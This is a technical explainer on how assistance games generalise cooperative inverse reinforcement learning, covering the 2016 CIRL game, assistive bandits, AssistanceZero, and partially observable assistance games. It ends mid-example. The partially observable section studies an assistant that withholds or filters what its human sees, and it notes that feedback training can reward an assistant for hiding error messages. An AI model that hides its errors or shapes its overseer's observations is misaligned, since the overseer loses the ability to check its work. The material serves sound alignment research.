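# How assistance games generalize cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

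## What does CIRL assume, and what does "assistance game" add?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without initially knowing what the person wants. The model is a two-player game between a human and an assistant, which older papers call a "robot". Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, and the assistant has to learn about it from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to make an autonomous system serve people's values when people are prone to misstate their objectives.

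Much of the later literature uses the term "assistance game" instead of CIRL. Some writers treat the two as synonyms. Others use "assistance game" for a wider class of games, in which the players may see different parts of the world, the human may still be learning what is good, or the assistant may serve several people at once. Theorems about the 2016 CIRL game do not necessarily hold in the wider class, so a reader has to know which game a result is about.

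### Background concepts

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of one actor making a series of decisions. At each step, the actor picks an action and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the actor has observed. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less.

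Planning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) observes behaviour and infers the reward function that it maximises. A machine that assisted someone by inferring their reward and then pursuing it would face two problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the machine adopts the inferred reward as its own, then after watching someone who wants coffee, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the machine's objective the human's reward. The harder problem is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody else to make it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell said that people who know a new robot is watching them will probably behave differently,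 often to be more informative.

IRL also needs some allowance for human error. Most Bayesian versions use a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better actions more often. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, writes the probability of action a in state s as

P(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)).

Here θ is the reward parameter, which determines the true reward function, and Q is the expected total reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The human chooses at random when β = 0 and becomes increasingly likely to choose the best action as β grows.

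A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem for one actor who cannot see the whole state. The actor receives observations and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states. The actor can choose optimally using only this belief, without the rest of the history. A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several actors who share a common payoff but act on different partial observations. Each model is harder to solve than the one before. Algorithms solve MDPs in polynomial time, while POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take time that grows doubly exponentially.

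### The 2016 game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

- S is the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state s′, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions when the parameter is θ.
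- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the current state and each selects an action. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and the state changes according to T. The reward counts as the assistant's payoff, but the assistant does not observe it. Its policy takes only past states and actions as input, so it cannot infer θ from the reward.

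An optimal policy pair is a human policy and an assistant policy that together give the highest expected reward. A best response, by contrast, is the policy that does best against one given policy of the other player. Teaching and learning appear in optimal play because a better-informed assistant increases the reward for both players, even though the definition doesn't make either one a goal.

### Paperclips and staples

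The 2016 paper works through a small game in which teaching is useful. A human and an assistant make office supplies, and a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1−θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely beforehand. The human moves first and makes two staples (0,2), one of each (1,1), or two paperclips (2,0). The assistant watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

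The assistant will learn nothing further before it acts, and the reward is linear in θ, so it should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. Suppose it expects an "expert" human, who makes the most valuable two items. Such a human makes two staples whenever θ is below ½ and one of each item only when θ is exactly ½. If the assistant sees (0,2), it concludes that θ is below ½, with a mean of ¼. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes staples. If it sees (1,1), it concludes that θ = ½ and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, against 45 for ninety staples.

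A human who foresees this chooses based on both what is made now and what will be made later. Making two staples now leads to 90 more later, worth 92(1−θ) in total. Making one of each leads to 50 more of each, worth 51 in total whatever θ is. Making two paperclips leads to 90 more, worth 92θ in total. With θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples, the totals compare as follows.

| Human makes | Worth at once | Assistant then makes | Worth later | Total |
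|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

A human who acts as if alone makes two staples and ends with 46.92. By giving up 0.02 immediately, the human can show the assistant that the preference is nearly balanced, and ends with 51. The human does best to switch from two staples to one of each, (1,1), where 92(1−θ) = 51, which is θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human switches from (1,1) to two paperclips at θ = 51/92. The assistant's best reply to this new policy is the same as before, so neither player has a reason to change.

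Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to an assistant running IRL. The example doesn't show how much teaching helps on average. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert pair earns 69.00 and the teaching pair 69.27. An assistant that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28.

In the same example, a Boltzmann-rational human with θ = 0.49 who looks only at the two items at hand values the three options at 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98. With β = 1, the human picks each about a third of the time. With β = 100, the probabilities are roughly 87, 12 and 2 per cent. This human makes mistakes but still does not teach, because the values in the formula leave out the choice's effect on the assistant.

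Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a larger test by simulating a navigation task on a grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered while the assistant watched. In the second half, the assistant steered alone from a random position. The simulated human either demonstrated like an expert or used an approximate best response, a more instructive demonstration that gave up some reward to be more typical of the true θ. Across 500 random reward parameters, with three and with ten features in the reward, the assistant estimated θ better after the instructive demonstrations and had less regret, which is the shortfall in reward compared with an assistant that knew θ. The expert path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive path in the paper's illustration visited both regions of high reward.

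A follow-up experiment varied how rational the assistant assumed the human to be. Instructive demonstrations worked best at an intermediate setting, because an assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing, while for one that expects perfection, many values of θ fit the same path. The "humans" in these runs were algorithms, so the results are evidence about what people would have an incentive to do, but not about whether they do it.

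### Theorem 1

A CIRL game is a kind of Dec-POMDP, since the players have different information and a common payoff. Solving it with the general Dec-POMDP method would be infeasible for all but very small games. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper avoids this by reducing every CIRL game to a single-actor POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For any policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same discounted reward.

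The proof uses an imaginary coordinator, a construction by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. The coordinator sees what both players see, which in CIRL means the state and the past actions, but not θ. At each step it gives the assistant an action and gives the human a list of actions, one for each possible θ. The human, who knows θ, takes the action listed for it. The coordinator compares that action with the list and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary POMDP. Each POMDP state pairs a CIRL state with a value of θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| states, and only θ is hidden from the coordinator.

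All this depends on θ being the only private information, meaning the only thing one player has observed and the other has not. In CIRL, that information arrives once, at the beginning. If each player instead received a private signal with two possible values at every step, then after 20 steps each could have any of more than a million signal histories, and the coordinator would have to track all of them for both players.

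The assistant's belief about θ is a sufficient statistic, so there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's actions depend only on those two things and θ. But the belief depends on the human's policy as well as the human's actions. In the paperclip game, an assistant that sees the human make two staples should have a mean estimate for θ of 1/4 if the human is an expert, about 0.22 if the human is teaching optimally, and 1/6 if the human makes staples only when θ is below 1/3. An assistant that is wrong about the human's policy will therefore reach the wrong belief even if it calculates correctly.

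The reduction makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. If θ could take ten values in the paperclip game, the coordinator would choose among 3¹⁰ sets of instructions for the human and three actions for the assistant, or 177,147 combinations. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier experiments as small in scale, with around ten or fewer reward parameters, and uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Finding an exact solution through Theorem 1 is infeasible at that size.

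### What CIRL takes for granted

Later work drops four assumptions of the model.

- The human knows θ from the start, and θ never changes. A person who is still discovering their own preferences, or who changes their mind halfway, falls outside the definition.
- Both players see the whole state and each other's actions. The human therefore has one piece of information that the assistant lacks, and the assistant has none that the human lacks.
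- There is one human, and the assistant's payoff is that human's reward. Economists who study principals and agents worry about employees with desires of their own, whereas in CIRL misalignment can come only from missing information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already mention a group of humans with competing objectives as an extension worth studying.
- The two players can agree on an optimal policy pair before the human learns θ. A game may have several such pairs, and a human following one of them can do badly with an assistant following another. The 2016 paper sets this problem aside. It concedes that nobody can program both actors to follow a set policy when one of them is a person, though the computed optimum might still help to train people as teachers.

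### The history of the name

The idea is older than CIRL. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied hidden-goal MDPs, in which an assistant can see an agent's actions but not its goal. The model is a POMDP that treats the agent's policy as part of the environment. Choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete even when actions are deterministic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL in which θ is a goal state. The important difference is that the human's policy is fixed, so the human cannot decide to teach. In the office supplies example, the 2014 approach would find the assistant's best response to an expert but would leave out the human's better move at θ = 0.49.

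*AssistanceZero* credits both papers with originating assistance games under other names. By 2020, researchers at Berkeley were using "assistance game" in place of "CIRL game". A progress report from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2020) said that the assistance game was "originally" a CIRL game. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) also treat the two terms as synonyms in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They call their own model, in which several humans may have different rewards, a multi-principal assistance game (MPAG).

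In the same year, Shah and colleagues (2020) defined assistance games more broadly, allowing partial observation. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), they did not study what partial observation changes. Emmons and colleagues do study it, under the name partially observable assistance game (POAG). The definition by Shah and colleagues also seems to differ from CIRL in its notion of a solution. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) adopts that notion, in which a solution is a policy for the assistant, whereas CIRL looks for the best pair of policies. In this respect, the definition by Shah and colleagues resembles the hidden-goal MDP more than the 2016 CIRL game.

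Hadfield-Menell uses "assistance game" broadly. The 2021 thesis calls CIRL the "base case" of assistance games, with a fully informed principal (the human for whom the assistant acts) and a reward that stays the same. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, and that the situation that ultimately matters has many people, changing rewards and a great deal of partial information. But in the general definition given a few minutes earlier, the human knew the goal. One of the researchers behind a 2019 paper on a human who is still learning the reward later discussed it in two blog posts. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* calls the paper's model an assistance game, although it breaks CIRL's first assumption, while *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* writes "CIRL/assistance games" as if the two were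 the same.

Researchers still use "assistance game" in different ways. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) describes assistance games as generalisations of CIRL to partial observability, which makes partial observability part of the term's meaning. Two papers from July 2026 return to the narrower usage, though neither reproduces the 2016 game exactly. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) say that assistance games were first called CIRL, and they use the same tuple. In their version, the human moves first at each step and the assistant sees the move before replying. The change is slight, since the players in the paperclip game already take turns.

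*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) also gives CIRL as another name for the framework, but departs further from it. The players play repeatedly and learn to cooperate as they go, θ may differ in every round, and the assistant sees the reward it has earned.

"Assistance game" therefore refers to a family of models, of which CIRL is the simplest well-studied member. In all of them, an assistant acts for one or more humans while uncertain about their reward, but they have little else in common. Theorem 1, for instance, applies under Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's definition because θ is still the only private information, but not under Garber and colleagues' definition, where the assistant may know things that the human has never seen.

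## What changes when the human does not know the reward, or does not play the best joint strategy?

In CIRL, the human already knows the reward. Real people often learn what they like by trying things, so an assistant watching them sees some choices that are experiments and others that reflect preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case using a standard problem from learning theory. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among N "arms", like the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives a random reward drawn from its own fixed distribution. The player does not know the distributions and has to divide the rounds between trying out arms and using the one that looks best.

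### The assistive bandit

In the assistive version, θ stands for the payout distributions, and neither player knows it at the start. Each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an arm, based on which arms the assistant has pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid. The assistant never sees the payment.

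The usual measure of success is regret, the reward that the pair loses by not pulling the best arm every time. If μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm pulled in round t, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)).

A pair is "consistent" if its average regret per round falls to zero in the long run.

In the bandit, the human gains private information in every round. Theorem 1's reduction does not apply because it requires the human to have all private information at the start. The bandit is therefore closer to the partially observable games of the next section.

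An assistant can easily help someone who already knows the best arm, even if that person sometimes makes mistakes. It pulls whichever arm the human has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, and the human suggests the better one 80 per cent of the time. The limit is then 1.5, which is what the same human acting alone would lose every 25 rounds on average.

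When the human is still learning the reward, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose the human knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, but doesn't know that the other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The human tries the unknown arm, gets nothing, and from then on suggests the familiar one. The assistant soon sees a clear majority for the familiar arm and pulls it forever. The pair never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake, and gets 0.3 less per round on average than it could. Chan and colleagues prove that this lock-in has a positive probability when the human is greedy, meaning that they always suggest the arm with the best record so far. They also prove that the pair avoids lock-in and is consistent if the assistant pulls every arm now and then, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise follows the most frequent suggestion.

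In an example from Hadfield-Menell, a person wants either coffee or tea each morning but does not know which they prefer. The right drink gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and making the drink themselves reduces the reward by 0.1. An assistant that waits a day and then copies the person's choice earns 0.5 a day on average, because the first choice was a guess. Without help, the person would soon earn 0.9 a day. The best assistant makes a drink on the first day so that the person can find out what they like, then lets the person choose on the second. From the third day it makes the right drink, and the pair earns 1 a day.

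### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a simple bandit strategy for arms that yield a reward of either 1 or 0. The player stays with the last arm if it yielded 1 and otherwise switches to another at random. This is a poor way to learn, because the player never improves. If one arm yields 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5, the player spends two rounds in seven on the worse arm.

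For an assistant, this human is ideal. Here is a possible start to a game with four arms.

| Round | Human suggests | Assistant infers | Assistant pulls | Reward (seen by the human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm 2 | Nothing yet | Arm 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Arm 2 | Arm 2 paid in round 1 | Arm 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 2 failed in round 2 | Arm 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Arm 2 | Arm 2 paid in round 3 | Arm 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Arm 1 | Arm 3 failed in round 4 | Arm 2 | … |

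Each suggestion reveals the previous reward. By round 5 the assistant knows that arm 2 has given a reward on two of its three pulls and arm 3 has given none on its only pull, which is everything the human knows. It can therefore choose not to follow a suggestion, as in round 3, and play the best bandit strategy instead. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret can match that of an optimal player who sees the rewards directly. A human who learns better may reveal less, because someone who keeps suggesting the same good arm gives the assistant little idea of how the last pull turned out.

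Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation, with four arms, 50 rounds and 100,000 runs for each strategy. They trained a neural network as the assistant for each type of simulated human. With assistance, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy, the Gittins index (an optimal rule for a lone learner who discounts later rewards). Across twelve variants of the strategies, assisted regret tended to be lower when the first five suggestions gave more information about the best arm (correlation −0.82).

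### The cost of a wrong human model

All of this depends on the assistant knowing how the human learns. The next table shows how much an assistant's help changed total reward. For the middle column, the researchers trained the assistant on the human's actual strategy. For the last column, they trained it on a human who knows the reward and occasionally makes mistakes.

| Human's actual strategy | Right model | Assumes the human knows the reward |
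|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy (best arm so far, with occasional random picks) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm with the probability that it is best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might be good) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, having an assistant that treated them as experts was worse than having no assistant. The loss in the middle column comes from imperfect training, since an assistant that copied every suggestion would have scored zero. Some wrong models of the human did little harm, and an assistant trained on the ε-greedy learner also improved the results of the next three strategies in the table. Every "human" in the study was one of these programs, so although the study shows that the model of the human matters, it does not show which model fits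 real people.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis warns that win-stay-lose-shift works only if the assistant interprets the human's suggestions correctly. The opposite strategy, win-shift-lose-stay, conveys just as much information. If the human uses one and the assistant expects the other, the assistant reads every success as a failure. Arms that give a reward 80 and 50 per cent of the time appear to give one 20 and 50 per cent of the time, and the assistant settles on the worse arm. In the worst case, the pair minimises the human's reward even though the human's behaviour reveals a great deal about the goal. The danger is smaller when the human's choices take effect directly, because staying with a losing arm then reduces the human's reward, which gives the human a reason to prefer win-stay-lose-shift.

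The thesis reports more robust behaviour in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant has to work out which recipe the human wants. Averaged over assistants with different models of the human, humans who taught, as in CIRL's optimal play, got the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time, even when they made random errors. Humans who acted as if alone succeeded about 70 per cent of the time without errors and about 40 per cent with them. The human's choice of ingredient has to help make the dish as well as signal the recipe, which leaves less room for arbitrary codes.

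Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should expect the human to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a block-building task with two possible shapes. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. An assistant that expects the human to act as if alone starts with a probability of ¼ for the first shape. A block at the side raises this only to ⅖, so the assistant completes the second shape. A human who wants the first shape cannot prevent this, however rational the assistant assumes them to be. An assistant that expects teaching correctly infers the first shape at once, because a human who wanted the second would have put the block on top. For a class of games like this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of best responses, starting from the human who acts alone, reaches an optimal policy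 pair.

Earlier critics warned that such an assistant is more sensitive to errors in its model of the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the assistant responds more readily to what the human does, whether or not the model is accurate, and so leaves the human with more control. The block example supports both claims. If the human teaches, the assistant that expects teaching is always right, while the one that doesn't is wrong a quarter of the time. But if the human acts as if alone, they will put the block at the side half the time when they want the second shape. The assistant that expects teaching then builds the wrong shape in ⅜ of all games, compared with ¼ for the other assistant.

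### Rewards that change

In the bandit, the human does not know the reward, which stays the same. In the online assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, θ changes, but the human sees its current value before acting. Neither model describes a person whose preferences change without their noticing.

The model also fixes the whole sequence of θs before play begins, so the user's preferences can drift or jump, but the assistant's actions cannot change them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when θ can depend on earlier rounds.

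They compare the players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight: a rule that gives the human an action for each θ, and a rule that gives the assistant a reply to each human action. Assistance regret is

α · (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward actually earned),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the players have to match the best pair. The main results use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so they guarantee about 63 per cent of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round.

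The reason for this factor is computational. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion policy pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that combines each human action with one reply. The human picks the best combination for the current θ. Each added combination helps less as the menu grows, and efficient algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee 1 − 1/e of the optimum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do better in this game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

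Without any prior agreement, the shortfall over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The human computes a good joint plan from past preferences and follows the human half of it. The assistant learns by trial and error which reply to each human action works best, and it can keep up because the plan rarely changes. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the human can use a series of actions to spell out a new policy for the assistant, and the rate improves to T^(1/2), the best possible. Halving the average shortfall per round then takes four times as many rounds, instead of sixteen times as many. It is an open question whether players can reach this rate without a code. The human's role also requires following a demanding algorithm, and the theorems do not cover people who play more casually.

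### Preferences with gaps

These models still assume that some θ ranks every pair of options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that people often find two options incomparable, not equally good. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick at random and reverse the choice next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks irrational to the assistant. This matters when the assistant can either act at once or defer to the human, because it always has reason to defer to a rational human but not always to an irrational one. They conclude that the model should allow the human to leave options unranked. Training data for language models usually doesn't allow this, because people have to choose one of two answers.

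### Building an assistant around a model of the human

Researchers who want a working assistant usually start by fixing a human policy, as Fern and colleagues did with hidden-goal MDPs. The game then becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone, and the human's actions are observations that carry information about θ. In Theorem 1's POMDP, the coordinator also has to choose the human's instructions. In the paperclip game with ten values of θ, fixing the human's policy cuts the options at the first step from 177,147 to three. However, the solution is only a best response to the chosen human model.

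*AssistanceZero* applies this approach to a version of the video game Minecraft. A human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Each possible house corresponds to a different reward parameter, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. The players have more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given step.

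The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The resulting assistant built none of the house, and the best of several modified versions built 7 per cent. Because the assistant does not know the goal, most of the blocks it places early in training are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing.

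In the AssistanceZero algorithm, one neural network predicts the type of block that belongs at each location, the human's next action, the value of the current situation and a promising move for the assistant. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose the assistant's action, and the network then trains on the results. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the human's block actions from 200 to 158.

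The choice of human model mattered here too. The team recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight human models with the recordings. Models trained only to maximise reward predicted people's actions badly, built much faster than people, and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. Paired with one of these models, AssistanceZero's assistant built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on example answers, built 3 per cent.

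Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained one at 1.7 and an expert human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. This is better evidence than simulations can give, but people in this task could see exactly what they wanted.

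### Does the framework say how to build one?

Rohin Shah, first author of the 2020 paper that broadened the term "assistance game", has objected that the framework describes what people want from an assistant without explaining how to build one. The algorithms need explicit probabilities over an enormous space of reward functions, and Shah sees no good technique for producing them. Deep learning might not produce a network that represents uncertainty about what the human wants, because training selects networks by their behaviour on the training examples, and networks without that uncertainty could behave equally well there. Shah also worries that a small error in the model of human behaviour could lead to a badly wrong reward.

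*AssistanceZero* weakens the first point, since its network produces useful probabilities across 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. But a house breaks down into separate blocks, and the researchers had a dataset of houses to train on. No comparable dataset exists for human preferences in general. The second point still holds, because the trained assistant did just as well with the tree search switched off. Any reasoning about uncertainty that remained was inside the network, and nobody had designed it.

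Assistants built on language models face the same problem, but nobody can list in advance what their users might ask for. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent such open-ended, evolving preferences, and proposes "open-universe" assistance games to do so. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the uncertainty explicit but limits it to a short list of things the user might mean. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to write the list and score how well each item fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble.

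On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a different user model from the one used to run the test, so the test allowed for some error about the human. But both were language models playing a person, and they may well share mistakes that a real user would expose.

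## What changes when neither player sees the whole situation?

In CIRL, both players see the whole state of the world, and the human's only private information is θ. But an assistant working on someone's computer may have read files that the person never opened, while the person knows things about the project that appear in no file. Emmons and colleagues model this situation as a partially observable assistance game (POAG), in which each player may see only part of the state.

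### The definition

A POAG has all the parts of a CIRL game and three more:

- Ωᴴ is the set of observations that the human can make.
- Ωᴿ is the set of observations that the assistant can make.
- O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the joint probability of the two observations, given the new state and both actions.

Each player chooses actions based on their own past observations and actions, and the human also knows θ.

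CIRL is the special case of a POAG in which both players observe the next state s′, the human's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ with certainty. Players in a POAG receive observations only after acting, so the game also needs an idle first step that reveals the starting state. After that, the players have the same information as in CIRL, and the same policy pairs are optimal.

### Why the small POMDP no longer works

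In a POAG, each player builds up a private history, and the coordinator from Theorem 1 needs an instruction for every history a player might have. If each player receives a private yes-or-no signal and has two actions at every step, the coordinator chooses among 65,536 pairs of instruction lists after three steps and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ after five. POAGs are in general as hard as two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard.

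A later shortcut for CIRL also fails in a POAG. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) relies on the human having full information in CIRL. A planner that knows how the assistant would respond to each human action can then calculate the human's best action for each θ without searching through lists of instructions. This shrinks the search as much as fixing the human's policy would, but still produces an optimal pair of policies. In a POAG, the human's best action depends on what they believe about the state and about the assistant's observations, so the planner cannot calculate it from the state and θ alone.

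If the players can tell each other everything they see, the game turns back into a POMDP.

### A human who does not know the reward

Emmons and colleagues do not discuss people who have to find out what they like, as in the assistive bandit, but their definition of a POAG covers this case. A POAG still gives θ to the human, but the unknown part of the reward can go into the hidden state instead of θ, and the human can receive observations that carry information about it. Θ then has only one member, so the human learns nothing from knowing θ.

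The assistive bandit fits as follows:

1. The state contains the arms' payout distributions, which stay the same throughout, and a record of the latest payout.
2. Each round of the bandit takes two steps. In the first, the human suggests an arm and the assistant observes the suggestion. The assistant's own action has no effect.
3. In the second step, the assistant pulls an arm, and the human's action has no effect. The state records a random payout from that arm. The human observes the arm and the payout, while the assistant observes nothing new.
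4. Both players receive the recorded payout as their reward in the following step. After the last payout, the game moves to a final state without rewards. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

This partially observable assistance game (POAG) reproduces the rules of Chan and colleagues' bandit game, including what each player knows when choosing. Maximising expected reward also minimises expected regret, because the players cannot change the reward the best arm would have given. The POAG also lets the human remember their own past suggestions, which allows some additional policies without ruling any out.

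The same method works for preferences that drift without the person noticing, because the hidden state can change during the game, whereas θ cannot.

### When showing less helps

Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant that shares the human's goal exactly may still do best by showing the human less. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by removing details or adding noise, without knowing the state.

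Interference in this sense does not necessarily deceive the human. A human who knows the assistant's policy can account for what the assistant tends to hide. They will be less certain about the state, but their probabilities will still be accurate.

### Passing on what the assistant knows

In one example, a human wants to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards. The human sees a list showing which of the ten versions are available. Only the assistant sees which versions are compatible with the machine's other software. It cannot send messages, but it can remove versions from the list before the human sees it. The players earn 1 if the human installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

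Every combination with at least one working version is equally likely. A human who sees the full list has to guess and succeeds about 53 per cent of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the human always succeeds, even if they take the list at face value. Every optimal policy pair in this game therefore involves interference.

The assistant has this incentive only because it knows something that the human doesn't. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human can work out everything the assistant observes, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. They illustrate this with an assistant that installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed, so a human who can't tell whether it worked should not run the experiment, and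 earns nothing. If the assistant first turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its errors. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's judgements, can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

The assistant also has no need to interfere if it can send the human messages that take no time or effort and can convey everything it has observed. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

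### Interfering actions and interfering policies

In the CUDA example, the assistant's action interferes with the human's observations, but its policy does not if the human knows that policy. A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can see from the shortened list which versions will work, which they could not have learned from the full list. Without that knowledge, they just have a list with some entries missing. Knowing the policy therefore removes the apparent contradiction with a classic result in decision theory, that more information never leaves a lone decision-maker worse off.

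A policy interferes if the assistant could act differently at some step and let a human who knows the policy learn more, without changing the effects on the world or the immediate reward. Doing nothing can count as interference. If an assistant knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle, it withholds what the human would have learned by watching it try.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every POAG has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere. They start with any optimal pair and replace the assistant's policy with a more informative one. The human can ignore the extra information and act as before, so the new pair gets just as much reward. To avoid an endless series of improvements, they choose the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state.

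This theorem does not cover a human who doesn't follow their policy in such a pair, and an assistant responding to such a human may need a policy that interferes.

### Learning preferences from a naive chooser

Suppose a human has to choose one of two computers in a shared cluster. The human cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. The right choice now earns a reward of 1. Later, the assistant will choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine on the human's behalf, and the right choice will earn 10.

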